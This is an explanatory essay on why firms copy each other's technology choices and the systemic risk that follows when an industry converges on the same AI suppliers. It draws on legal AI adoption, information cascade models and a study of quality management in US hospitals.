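# Imitation between firms and the systemic risk of everyone adopting the same AI systems

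## Why many firms end up with the same technology

Firms in one industry often adopt the same technology within a few years of each other. Economists and sociologists studied this pattern long before AI, under names such as herd behaviour, bandwagons and institutional isomorphism. It matters for AI because when a whole industry uses the same system, a fault in that system can affect every firm at once.

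Law is a cautious profession, yet most of the largest US law firms now buy from the same AI supplier. Harvey, a company launched in 2022, sells an AI system that lawyers use for research, contract analysis and drafting. Fortune (2025) reported that it grew from 40 customers to 235 during 2024. By September 2026 it had more than 3,000, according to the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi (2026) in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. That month, Harvey (2026) said its customers included 80% of the Am Law 100, the hundred US law firms with the highest revenue. This is the company's own count, and some of these firms may use Harvey for only a few tasks or alongside a competitor's product.

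A law firm that buys Harvey also depends on companies it has no contract with. Harvey is the *vendor*, the company that sells the finished product. The product runs on one or more *foundation models*, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that other companies use to build many different products. In May 2026 Harvey listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with software that splits a lawyer's request into parts and picks a model for each. The models run in data centres, and vendors usually rent the computing power from a *cloud provider*. Harvey (2025) planned to reach Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud and Google's models through Google's own.

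The number of vendors in a market is a poor guide to how many independent systems they use. Harvey's Swedish rival Legora also built its business on language models it does not own, as LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) pointed out, so a law firm that switches from one to the other may still depend on the same underlying models. The number of vendors can also understate the number of systems, because a single vendor can use models from several developers. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) presents this as a source of resilience. Harvey has also begun to train its own model, starting from an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the parameters for others to run and modify.

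### The argument in four links

The worry about everyone adopting the same AI is a chain of four claims:

1. Firms copy the decision to adopt from each other.
2. They converge on a few suppliers, whether vendors, model developers or cloud providers.
3. The suppliers' systems fail together, through a shared interruption or a shared error.
4. The joint failure does more harm than the same number of separate failures would.

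The fourth claim is about *systemic risk*, the risk that a failure impairs a whole sector or economy, beyond the sum of separate losses. Suppose a hundred firms each face a 1% chance on any given day that their AI system stops working. If they use a hundred unrelated systems, one firm a day is out of action on average, and the chance that more than ten stop on the same day is below one in a hundred million. If they all use one system, the average is still one firm a day, but all hundred stop together on one day in a hundred, on average. If harm adds up firm by firm, the two arrangements are equally bad over time. Sharing is worse only if the hundredth simultaneous failure does more harm than the first. It often would, because a client whose law firm is stuck can go to another only if some firms are still working.

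Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Firms might copy the decision to adopt AI but choose dozens of different suppliers, or they might share a supplier whose mistakes appear in different places for different users. The risk can also exist without the first link, imitation. If all eighty of those large law firms had tested every product on the market and independently chosen Harvey, an interruption at Harvey would stop just as many lawyers from working.

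A product's popularity is weaker evidence that it works well when firms have copied each other. If eighty firms each ran a careful trial before adopting it, at least one would probably have found any serious flaw. But if they followed two or three early adopters, the product has had only two or three trials. The remedies also differ. Firms that copy need better information about what the product does, while rules on competition or backup suppliers are more useful where firms each chose well but settled on the same product.

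### Three pressures toward sameness

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives the standard sociological account of why organisations in the same field grow so similar. It attributes the similarity to three pressures.

*Coercive* pressure comes from whoever has power over the organisation, such as a government or a customer it depends on. If a large bank told its outside law firms that it would no longer pay for junior staff to read documents by hand, the firms would have to buy software for the job, whatever they thought of it.

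*Normative* pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins taught a course on AI and the future of law at Harvard in spring 2026. If most law schools came to offer a similar course, rival firms would hire graduates who expect to use much the same tools.

*Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty. A managing partner who cannot tell whether an AI product works copies what a respected firm has done. DiMaggio and Powell call the resulting similarity between organisations *mimetic isomorphism*. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, by Roberts and Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes a likely model for other firms. Allen & Overy let the start-up Harvey experiment inside the firm, then rolled its system out to 3,500 lawyers. Roberts and Wilkins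 think this gave Harvey's credibility an enormous boost, but that does not establish that later buyers skipped their own trials.

Reis and Pinheiro Junior (2025) apply all three pressures to AI, naming regulatory compliance, industry benchmarks and competitive imitation as influences on adoption. Their essay is theoretical and does not measure how strong each pressure is. The strength of each matters because all three produce the same visible result, but only mimetic pressure involves copying. A regulation or a curriculum can influence every firm separately, without any of them looking at what the others do.

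### Five reasons for identical choices

Economists sort the same behaviour by motive. In a review of herding in finance, Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguished cases where other people's actions change one's own payoff, where managers protect their reputations, and where people draw information from what others do. It helps to split the payoff cases into rivalry and shared use and to add the case of no influence, which gives five categories.

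**A common cause** is a simple explanation and often a good one. When a supplier cuts its price, or a new model turns out to read contracts well, a hundred firms can independently reach the same decision. The founders of the legal AI company Harvey started with early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Models of that ability then became available to the whole legal market at about the same time, which is enough to explain some of the rush that followed.

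**Learning from others** means treating another firm's choice as evidence. This can be sensible, since the other firm may know something, but it can also lead one firm after another to set aside good evidence of its own, which economists call an information cascade. Much depends on which firms they watch. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulated 1,000 firms, 1% of which started out "digital". Digital firms earned an average return of 150% per period, against 15% for the rest. When firms copied whatever was common among their neighbours, adoption barely spread, and the median run ended with 1.2% of firms digital. When they looked only at neighbours who were outperforming them, adoption took off in nearly every run. The simulation includes no real firms, and copying successful firms works well in it partly because it assumes the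 technology is extremely profitable.

**Fear of losing to rivals** can lead a firm to adopt a technology even if it learns nothing about the technology from them. If AI software lets competing law firms draft a contract in half the time and cut their fees, a firm that thinks the software is mediocre may still have to buy it. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*, meaning that one firm's adoption makes adoption more worthwhile for its rivals. But when the benefit comes from being ahead, a firm may gain less from buying a system that all its rivals already have.

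*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how managers may copy one another to protect their reputations. Two managers might decide in turn whether to buy an expensive system, when nobody yet knows which of them has good judgement. The first buys, but the second has run a pilot that went badly. If the second buys anyway and the system disappoints, observers may blame bad luck because both managers made the same choice. If the second refuses and the system succeeds, that manager is the only one who was wrong. Buying is therefore safer for the second manager's career even when the pilot was right, so the manager ignores information the firm paid for. Economists call this *reputational herding*. Scharfstein and Stein thought it required able managers to receive similar evidence, so that agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability. *Herd Behavior and Investment: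 Comment*, by Ottaviani and Sørensen, showed that herding occurs in the same model without that assumption, except in degenerate cases.

Roberts and Wilkins quote Marc Andrusko, of the venture capital firm a16z, as saying, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." The remark describes the appeal of a safe choice exactly, but it is weak evidence that any manager bought Harvey for that reason. Roberts and Wilkins use it to illustrate the trust that Harvey won through security and governance, and a16z is an investor in the company.

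One reason firms choose the same technology is that its benefits grow with the number of users. A law firm gains more from a system that clients, opposing counsel and new recruits already know than from an equally good one that nobody else uses, because it can exchange files with other offices without converting them and new staff need less training.

The five reasons leave different traces:

| Reason | What to expect if it dominates | Imitation? |
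|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Adoption follows price and quality; news about other firms changes nothing | No |
| Learning from others | Firms with little evidence of their own react most; bad results at early adopters slow the later ones | Yes |
| Fear of losing to rivals | Firms react to direct competitors and ignore adopters in other markets | Yes |
| Manager's reputation | Hired managers follow more than owners do, above all when outsiders can see the choice | Yes |
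| Benefits that grow with users | Firms pick the product their clients and partners use, even over a slightly better one | Yes |

Imitation here means adopting something because others have adopted it, whatever the reason for following them. Its opposite is *independent evaluation*, in which a firm decides from its own evidence about costs and benefits, without inferring value from others' choices. By that definition, four of the five count as imitation. Learning from others and concern for reputation are the more worrying kinds because they can spread a bad product through an industry. A firm that responds to rivals or joins a widely used system may have judged its interests correctly.

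The motives for imitation differ in how strongly they push firms toward the same AI system. A firm that fears its rivals has a reason to adopt AI, but any supplier that keeps it competitive will do. If it benefits from using the same product as other firms, it has a reason to choose that particular product. A manager worried about blame will probably want the best-known supplier's product.

### Why clustered adoption proves nothing by itself

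Popular writing on AI tends to infer from widespread adoption that firms copied each other. *The Copycat Economy*, an essay in the newsletter Untangled, asserts that firms took up generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) because everyone else was doing it. As signs of trouble, it cites a fall in adoption among large companies and a study in which 95% of organisations saw no return. Those figures are consistent with copying, but they are equally consistent with many firms testing the technology in good faith and finding it harder to use than it looked.

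Firms in an industry may act alike because each responds to how common a behaviour is among the others, which the economist Charles Manski calls an endogenous effect, or because they are similar firms in similar circumstances, which he calls a correlated effect. He named the difficulty of telling these apart the *reflection problem*. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) explained it with the example of a person and a mirror. An observer who knew nothing of optics could watch the person and the image move together forever without working out whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

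A stripped-down version of the linear model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows how complete the confusion can be. Let a firm's probability of adopting be its own inclination plus some fraction *b* of the adoption rate in its group. Averaging over the group gives

adoption rate = average inclination ÷ (1 − *b*).

An industry could reach 80% adoption with or without copying. In one case, *b* might be zero and the average inclination 80%, because the product is good and firms can see that. In another, *b* might be 0.75 and the average inclination only 20%, with copying raising adoption to four times that level (0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80). More data on the adoption rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

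Comparing several industries is less help in detecting imitation than one would hope. Manski (1993) found that a researcher who does not already know which firms look to which others cannot work this out from their behaviour, or even establish that any influence exists. Even when the groups are known, estimation works only if firms' characteristics are moderately related to the groups they belong to. If all the firms in a group have the same characteristics, each firm's traits equal the group average, and nobody can separate their effects. If characteristics are unrelated to the groups, every group has the same average adoption rate and there is nothing to compare. Manski took no position on whether social effects are common. He thought economists and sociologists had disagreed about it for so long because the available data could not readily settle the matter.

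The order in which firms adopted a technology doesn't show whether they copied each other. The law firm Allen & Overy adopted the AI system Harvey early and many other firms adopted it later, but a large firm with a mandate from its leadership would probably adopt early even if no other firm was watching.

Manski listed three sources of evidence on such effects: records of behaviour, people's own statements about why they acted, and experiments that assign people to groups at random. The statements can be unreliable, because a manager who copied other firms to avoid blame has good reason to say that the firm ran a thorough evaluation.

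A randomized experiment can separate the influence of other firms from common causes. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of a sample of firms what share of their competitors use AI, and tell the other half nothing. Because the split is random, prices, product quality, firm size and management talent will be about the same in both halves. If the informed firms then adopt AI at a different rate, the information about competitors caused the difference. Economists have run experiments of this type on European firms.

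One experiment of this kind can show that firms follow each other but not why, because learning, rivalry, reputation and shared use would all produce some reaction to the same news. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to randomly vary what firms are told. For example, they could give some firms news about direct competitors and others news about distant industries, or give all firms adoption figures but include the adopters' results for only some.

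## How a cascade of copying can mislead a whole industry

Two papers showed that firms can copy each other into a bad decision even when every firm reasons correctly and no manager is protecting a reputation. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) mainly studied a choice between adopting and rejecting something, while *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) studied a choice among many options.

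### Why the third firm ignores its own trial

Suppose law firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI system that reviews contracts. The system is equally likely to be good or bad, and at its price a firm should buy if it thinks the system is more likely good than bad. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. It can see whether earlier firms bought, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

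The first firm buys if its trial goes well and refuses if it goes badly. The second firm can work out that result from the first firm's decision. If the first firm bought and the second firm's trial also goes well, the second buys too. If the second firm's trial goes badly instead, the two results cancel out and it tosses the coin.

Now suppose both have bought, and the third firm's trial goes badly. Bayes' rule compares how probable this evidence would be under each possibility:

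- **If the system is good**, the first firm buys with probability 0.6. The second buys after a good trial (0.6) or after a bad trial and a lucky toss (0.4 × ½ = 0.2), so with probability 0.8. Both buy with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The third firm's bad trial has probability 0.4, which makes 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 in all.
- **If the system is bad**, both buy with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28. The third firm's bad trial has probability 0.6, which makes 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168.

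The chance that the system is good is therefore 0.192 ÷ (0.192 + 0.168), or 53%, so the third firm should buy it despite the result of its own trial.

The fourth firm knows that the third would have bought whatever its own trial showed, so it learns nothing from the third firm's purchase. It therefore faces the same decision as the third firm and makes the same choice, as does every later firm, a pattern called an information cascade. If the first two firms both decline, the opposite cascade starts and nobody buys. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third firm decides as if it were the first.

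### How often the industry is wrong

If the system is good, the first two firms start a buying cascade with probability 0.48 and a refusing cascade with probability 0.28. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree and the process begins again. The chance of ending in the correct cascade is thus 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28), about 63%. For a trial of accuracy *p*, Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the general formula

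chance of a correct cascade = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

Cascades also start early. At 60% accuracy, the chance that ten firms have decided without starting one is below one in a thousand.

A firm that ignored the others and followed its own trial would be right 60% of the time, and watching the others raises that to about 63%. If 101 firms ran independent trials and went with the majority result, they would be right about 98% of the time.

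| Accuracy of one trial | Chance of a correct cascade | Chance that the majority of 101 trials is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 75% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from trials that firms ran and then ignored. Once a cascade starts, later choices add no information. The order of the evidence also matters. If the first two trials are good and the next ninety-nine are bad, all 101 firms can still adopt the system.

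A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares this with an industry where firms can see each other's trial results as well as their purchases. There the evidence keeps accumulating, and firms eventually make the right choice. When firms see only purchases, they get less than half of the possible improvement over acting alone, however accurate the trials are. Another remedy is to have the early firms decide without seeing each other's choices, which keeps those choices informative for later firms.

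A slightly better-informed leader can make the outcome worse. If the first firm's trial is 61% accurate and everyone else's 60%, the second firm defers to the first, and so do all the others. The industry is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if every firm's trial were 60% accurate. The survey mentions that judges of the ancient Hebrew high court guarded against this problem by voting in inverse order of seniority, so that junior judges could not follow senior ones.

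The model so far assumes that trials are free. If they cost even a little, the second firm has no reason to run one. Once the first firm has bought, a good result would support buying too, and a bad one would only balance the evidence from the first firm's purchase. Neither result would make refusing the better choice, so the second firm and every firm after it copy without testing, and the whole industry relies on one trial. The cost of trials probably matters more for AI systems than the coin tosses do, because a serious trial takes up skilled people's time.

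Banerjee's model is closer to the choice of a supplier. As the 2021 survey explains it, one option on a continuous scale is right and all the others are worth nothing. Some people have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, and they don't know which. Someone who sees an earlier person pick an option knows that it may be right and that an option slightly to one side is almost certainly wrong. People therefore do better to copy exactly, and everyone can settle on the same wrong option. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a near miss is worthless. The second-best AI product is usually worth nearly as much as the best, so buyers in a real market have less reason to copy the exact choice.

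### What one public test can do

A cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. Whether three firms have bought the system or three hundred, the next firm estimates a 63% chance that the system is good before running its own trial. Suppose a bar association then publishes a test that is no more accurate than one firm's trial, and the system fails it. The firm's estimate drops to 53%. If its own trial then goes badly, the estimate falls to 43% and the firm refuses to buy. If the trial goes well, the estimate returns to 63% and the firm buys.

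The public test only makes firms use their own trials again, and a new cascade can then form in either direction. The test can have this effect even if it is less accurate than a private trial. In this example, any accuracy above about 53% is enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated public releases when private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public information, a correct cascade is in progress at the thousandth decision 81% of the time. One release per thousand decisions, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

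Public information released after a cascade has begun helps every firm that has yet to decide. But a weak test published before the first firm decides can do harm, because all the firms may follow it and ignore their own trials, just as they would follow a slightly better-informed leader.

Even a suspicion that the product has changed can break a cascade. The 2021 survey gives an example in which, after a hundred decisions, there is a 10% chance that the product's quality is redrawn at random. Half of these draws leave the quality as it was, so the chance of an actual change is 5%. The next firm still goes back to its own evidence, and the chance that the industry reverses its choice is a little over 9%. A supplier that replaces the AI model in its product could create this kind of doubt.

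In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that an incorrect cascade may have started and then reversed. But the growers could also have adopted the corn for its yield and dropped it for its taste, without copying their neighbours.

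A cascade's fragility also depends on firms copying mainly to learn from one another. If they use a product because their clients use it too, each new adopter gives the others more reason to keep it, and one bad test result may change very little.

### Do people behave this way?

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with two urns. One contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other contained the reverse, so a drawn ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six participants took turns seeing one ball drawn from it and guessing the urn, and earned money for a correct guess. Later participants knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the earlier evidence was lopsided enough to make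 one possible.

Later experiments found people less willing to follow others. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants who appear to be in a cascade are reasoning by Bayes' rule. They found little sign of it, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments. To earn as much as possible, participants should have abandoned their private signal as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. When following others paid best, participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs, slightly more than choosing at random would have earned. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that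 Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the signals even though the true values were known, and that doing so can make rational behaviour look irrational.

If firms are as stubborn as Weizsäcker's average participant, fewer industries will make the wrong choice. In the law firm example, the odds that the third firm's bad trial is misleading are only 8 to 7, so a stubborn firm would trust its trial and refuse to buy. If every firm behaved this way and knew that the others did, copying would begin only when buyers outnumbered refusers by three, and the chance of a correct cascade would rise from 63% to 77%. Individual firms would sometimes make the wrong choice for themselves, but later firms would learn more from their choices.

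It is unclear how far these experimental results carry over to business. Participants know how reliable their private signal is, while a managing partner can only guess whether a rival's trial was better than the firm's own. The 2021 survey also cites an experiment on financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, some of whom ignored their own signals and followed the incorrect choices of others.

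People can also mistakenly treat every adopter as independent evidence. A firm that sees twenty buyers and assumes each acted on its own 60%-accurate trial will put the odds in the system's favour at more than 3,000 to 1. If the purchases came from a cascade, the correct odds are 12 to 7. In models where people reason like this, the herd becomes more confident as it grows, and a single public test no longer breaks it.

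### What happens when the assumptions change

Critics of the model point out that firms can often see how a product turned out for others, differ in their costs and information, can wait before buying, and can choose how much to buy. Each of these can weaken a cascade, though less reliably than one might expect.

Visible results can expose a bad product, but they don't show how good an untried product is. The 2021 survey describes a model with two options, one worth either 1 or −1 and the other worth either 2 or −2. Everyone sees the payoff of every option chosen. If the first option is worth 1, people may stay with it forever and never discover that the other is worth 2. Similarly, a law firm would notice if a popular AI system lost it money, but it might never learn that a less popular system was better.

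Differences between firms help the industry avoid being misled if some firms have much better information than the rest. A well-informed firm that decides late can refuse after many others have bought, and the next firm can learn a lot from that refusal. If there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, the industry eventually reaches the right choice, although it may take a very long time. Even then, the industry never becomes certain if every trial has a minimum cost, because firms stop running trials once the crowd seems reliable enough. Differences in the cost of adoption make purchases harder to interpret, since a buyer may have had good evidence or may just have found the product cheap to adopt.

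Waiting changes when firms act more than how accurately they choose. The firm with the best information has the least to gain from watching others, so it tends to move first. In one model in the survey, all the other firms wait until that firm acts and then copy it immediately, which produces a sudden rush based on a single firm's evidence. If firms keep receiving private evidence and can drop a project later, many may quit at about the same time, but they end up making the correct choice.

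Firms can learn more from each other's choices when those choices are continuous rather than yes or no. If firms could buy any number of licences, a cautious firm might buy 40 and a confident one 400, and later firms could infer how well each trial had gone. Adding only a few intermediate options helps less. Suppose trials are 70% accurate and firms can commit fully, halfway or not at all, with large errors doing disproportionately more harm than small ones. The first firm then goes halfway whatever its trial shows, because a full commitment is too risky, so its choice reveals nothing and every later firm also goes halfway. Going from three options to five cuts the eventual error by more than half. With trials that are only 51% accurate, however, even 49 options are no better than three. Even if many firms run cautious pilot projects, their choices may therefore provide very little information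 about whether the product works.

### When copying makes a crowd more informative

*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes conditions under which copying is useful to other firms. In its model, each firm sees how many of the last few firms adopted a product but doesn't know when adoption began. Some firms know for certain whether the product is good. Firms with low costs adopt it either way, and firms with high costs adopt it only if they are confident enough that it is good. In equilibrium, a high-cost firm that doesn't know the quality adopts only if every firm it can see has adopted.

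Suppose half the firms have low costs, a fifth know the product's quality, and each sees the last three choices. Antić and Pei's formula then measures how strongly three adoptions in a row suggest that the product is good. Such a run is 1.7 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one if uninformed high-cost firms never copy it, and 2.4 times as likely if they always do.

The reason is that copying prolongs runs of adoption more when the product is good than when it is bad. If it is good, informed firms adopt it because they know its quality, and uninformed firms copy them, so the run continues. If it is bad, the one firm in ten that is both informed and high-cost refuses it, which ends the run. A firm that sees three adoptions may be seeing the end of a much longer run, and a longer run is more likely to include choices by informed firms.

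The effect requires each firm to see at least two others. It can also reverse when the only firms aware of a product are those that know its quality or have seen a recent adopter. Copying then keeps low-cost firms aware of the product, and they adopt it whatever its quality, which makes adoption weaker evidence of quality. The evidence weakens most when low-cost firms are common and informed ones are rare.

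When the model allows several equilibria, every type of firm does at least as well in the one with the most copying as in any other. But that equilibrium also has more firms using the same product. In the example above, copying raises adoption of a good product from 60% of firms to 100%, and of a bad one from 50% to 67%. The benefit depends on a steady supply of firms that know whether the product is good and act on it, and the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues has no such firms.

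### Copying what is common and copying what succeeds

Firms can copy what many others do, which organisation researchers call *frequency-based* imitation, or copy those who perform well, which they call *success-based* imitation. In the simulation by Almirall and colleagues, frequency-based copying barely spread the technology, while success-based copying brought it to 90% of firms in the median run.

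Under frequency-based copying, each simulated firm adopted once a certain share of all its neighbours had done so. This threshold averaged 70% in the baseline, and it was hard to reach because so few firms had adopted at the start. Under success-based copying, the threshold applied only to neighbours worth more than the firm itself, and digital firms grew so fast that they soon made up most of this smaller group. The simulation therefore shows that frequency-based copying has trouble starting from a handful of adopters, but not what it would do in an industry where half the firms have already adopted.

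Cascades from success-based copying also disappeared when digital firms earned only one and a half to two times the return of other firms. It also mattered which firms adopted first. On one network near the tipping point, cascades occurred in 86% of runs when the first adopters were the best-connected firms, 47% when their positions were random and 16% when they were all in one cluster. If real markets work similarly, a supplier gains more from a few widely watched customers than from the same number in a single cluster.

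Copying successful firms works better than copying popular choices only if the technology caused the firms' success. The simulation assumes this. In a real industry, a law firm may be profitable because of its clients, and it may have bought an AI system because it had money to spend. A rival that copied the purchase would then be copying a result of the firm's success.

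## Total quality management in American hospitals

An organisation that buys an AI system, such as a law firm, can fit it to its own work or use it as supplied. If late buyers copy the set-up as well as the purchase, a fault in the common set-up will reach more of them. In most models of copying, however, everyone who adopts a product gets the same thing. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) observed that most research on how practices spread had concentrated on the decision to adopt and usually assumed that the practice itself stayed the same.

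One exception is a study of which American hospitals adapted *total quality management* (TQM) and which took the standard version. It covered more than 2,700 hospitals. TQM is a management programme that many hospitals introduced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The evidence on whether it worked is more favourable than its critics suggest. They often call it a management fad, meaning a technique that many firms take up quickly and later drop or reduce to a formality.

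### From factories to hospitals

Under TQM, staff look for faults in the way work is organised. Suppose patients with pneumonia wait too long for antibiotics. A team of doctors, nurses and pharmacists lists every step between a patient's arrival and the first dose, times each one, and finds that prescriptions sit in a tray for forty minutes. The team changes that step and measures again. The older approach, quality assurance, concentrated on individuals. Colleagues reviewed a doctor's past cases and corrected or disciplined anyone who fell short of the accepted standard.

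The methods came from manufacturing. The American consultants W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, and many American companies took an interest around 1980, when they were losing customers to Japanese competitors. Juran argued that a process also produces a service, and that people can analyse this process with the same statistics, though he acknowledged that the results of a service are harder to measure.

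Several groups then carried the idea into hospitals. The National Demonstration Project, which began in 1987, paired 21 health care organisations with quality experts from industry. Hospital executives also heard about TQM from one another. Conrad's *Editorial* (1991) introduced a journal issue on TQM in which two authors from the Henry Ford Health System explained the concepts. The journal's publisher belonged to the foundation of the executives' professional college.

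The most powerful promoter of total quality management was probably the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals. Most hospitals relied on its approval to qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. *Quality improvement and hospital financial performance* (Alexander, Weiner and Griffith, 2006) reports that the Commission encouraged hospitals to adopt these methods and simplified its standards to make that easier. In the same period, government and insurers moved from reimbursing hospitals for the cost of care toward payments fixed in advance, which gave every hospital a new reason to cut waste.

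Hospitals therefore had a shared reason to adopt TQM, and they also faced pressure from an accreditor and their own profession. TQM's rapid spread alone is not evidence that hospitals copied each other.

Hospitals also had good reasons to adapt total quality management. Alexander and colleagues note that patients vary far more than parts on a production line. Hospitals did not directly control the doctors who did the clinical work, and those doctors tended to see the programme as business practices encroaching on their profession.

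### A test from city government

The standard method for telling whether organizations adopt a practice out of need or conformity comes from *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's study of civil service reform in American cities. Between 1880 and 1935, many cities stopped giving municipal jobs to political supporters and began hiring by examination.

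Cities adopted the reform quickly where their state required it. In other states it spread slowly. A city's characteristics in those states, such as its size and share of immigrants, helped to predict whether it would adopt the reform in the early years, but not in the later ones. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the first cities had adopted the reform to deal with their own problems, while later ones adopted it because people had come to see it as part of any proper city government.

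The same reasoning applies to other practices. If hospitals adopt a programme to solve a problem, those with the worst problem should adopt it soonest, whereas the severity of their own problem should matter less if they are copying other hospitals. A researcher can measure, at each date, how well the characteristics of organisations that have not yet adopted the practice predict which will adopt it next. If these predictions become less accurate over time, that suggests the motive has changed.

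The test uses more information than the adoption rate alone and does not rely on managers' accounts of their motives. But it infers conformity from the disappearance of a correlation, which can happen for many reasons. For example, a researcher may have failed to measure the characteristics that mattered to the later adopters.

### How early and late hospitals differed

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, extended the test from whether hospitals adopted TQM to which practices they adopted. Using a survey and archival records, they compared each hospital's quality practices with the pattern among other adopters. They treated a close match as high conformity and a departure from the pattern as customisation.

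Suppose there are ten possible TQM practices and most adopters use the same seven. A hospital that introduces exactly those seven conforms completely. Another might use only three of them and add two of the less common practices because it has many elderly patients and few specialists. Both would answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they had TQM.

Early adopters tended to customise the programme and gained efficiency from it, while later adopters tended to take the standard form and gained *legitimacy*, meaning outsiders accepted them as properly run hospitals. A study of more than 2,700 hospitals can detect quite small differences, so the effects may be small even though their direction is clear.

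AcaWiki's reader-written summary of the study, *Customization or conformity?*, lists its five predictions and reports strong support for the overall framework. The first was that later adopters would conform more. Two others were that ties to more hospitals already using TQM, through alliances or a shared hospital system, would increase conformity among late adopters and reduce it among early adopters.

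The prediction makes sense if hospitals learn different things from their ties at different times. An early adopter can learn from a partner which methods failed and why, which helps it design its own version. Once a standard version exists, a hospital may mostly learn from its partners what a normal programme looks like.

A simple equation can express this reversal. Let *t* be the number of years since the programme first appeared and *n* the number of a hospital's partners that have adopted it:

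conformity = *a* + *bt* + *cn* + *d*(*t* × *n*).

One more partner then changes conformity in year *t* by *c* + *dt*. With the invented values *c* = −2 and *d* = 1, an extra partner lowers conformity by one point in the first year and raises it by three points in the fifth.

Contact with other adopters is weak evidence of blind copying, because hospitals in an alliance could discuss the results of adoption. In the simplest cascade models, firms see only what others adopted.

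The remaining predictions were that conformity would be associated with greater legitimacy and lower efficiency. On this account, a late adopter that took the standard version might have chosen reasonably, because the approval of an accreditor or a large insurer is worth money to a hospital even if the programme does little for its patients or its costs.

### What else could produce the pattern

Late adopters' decisions may depend less on their own circumstances for reasons other than conformity. Ansari and colleagues contrast economic explanations, in which general information about a practice's value grows over time, with sociological ones, in which the pressure to conform grows. Both explanations are consistent with late adopters looking alike.

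Falling costs can make need a weaker predictor of adoption, but only in some circumstances. Suppose TQM costs $700,000 and would save hospitals between nothing and $1 million each. Only the hospitals with the most to gain adopt it. If the cost falls to $400,000, those that would save between $400,000 and $700,000 join them, so the new adopters still need TQM more than the remaining hospitals do. If it falls to $20,000, nearly every remaining hospital adopts, and need predicts almost nothing about which ones do. A researcher who knows the costs can check which of these situations applies.

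**Selection** is harder to spot, because it can weaken the link between characteristics and adoption even when nothing changes for any hospital. Suppose half of large hospitals and half of small ones have a chief executive who is keen on TQM, which the researcher cannot observe. Each year, a large hospital that has not yet adopted does so with probability 80% if its chief executive is keen and 20% otherwise. For small hospitals the figures are 40% and 10%. Large size therefore always doubles the chance of adoption, and no hospital pays any attention to the others. The researcher sees this:

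| Year | Share of remaining large hospitals that adopt | Share of remaining small hospitals that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 22% |
| 3 | 24% | 19% |

Size seems to lose most of its importance within three years because large hospitals with keen chief executives adopt almost immediately and leave the comparison. By the start of the third year, only 6% of the remaining large hospitals have a keen chief executive, compared with 31% of the small ones. To avoid mistaking this for a real decline in the effect of size, researchers need data on managers as well as on organisations. Young, Charns and Shortell (2001), in *Top manager and network effects on the adoption of innovative management practices*, examined both kinds of influence on TQM adoption in a system of public hospitals.

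Late adopters may have taken the common version because other hospitals had already corrected it. A hospital that adopts a well-tested standard may have evaluated it carefully. Some of the difference between early and late adopters is also almost automatic, because the first hospitals had no settled version to take.

If the standard version had become the best one, though, hospitals that adopted it should have become more efficient. The results of Westphal and colleagues suggest the opposite. This is evidence against the explanation, but early adopters had also had more time to benefit. Alexander and colleagues point out that treatment costs may rise at first, while a hospital changes its routines and invests in data systems, and fall only later. A hospital that adopted recently could therefore look inefficient whichever version it chose. Hospitals already in difficulty could also have chosen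 the standard version because they lacked the staff to adapt the programme.

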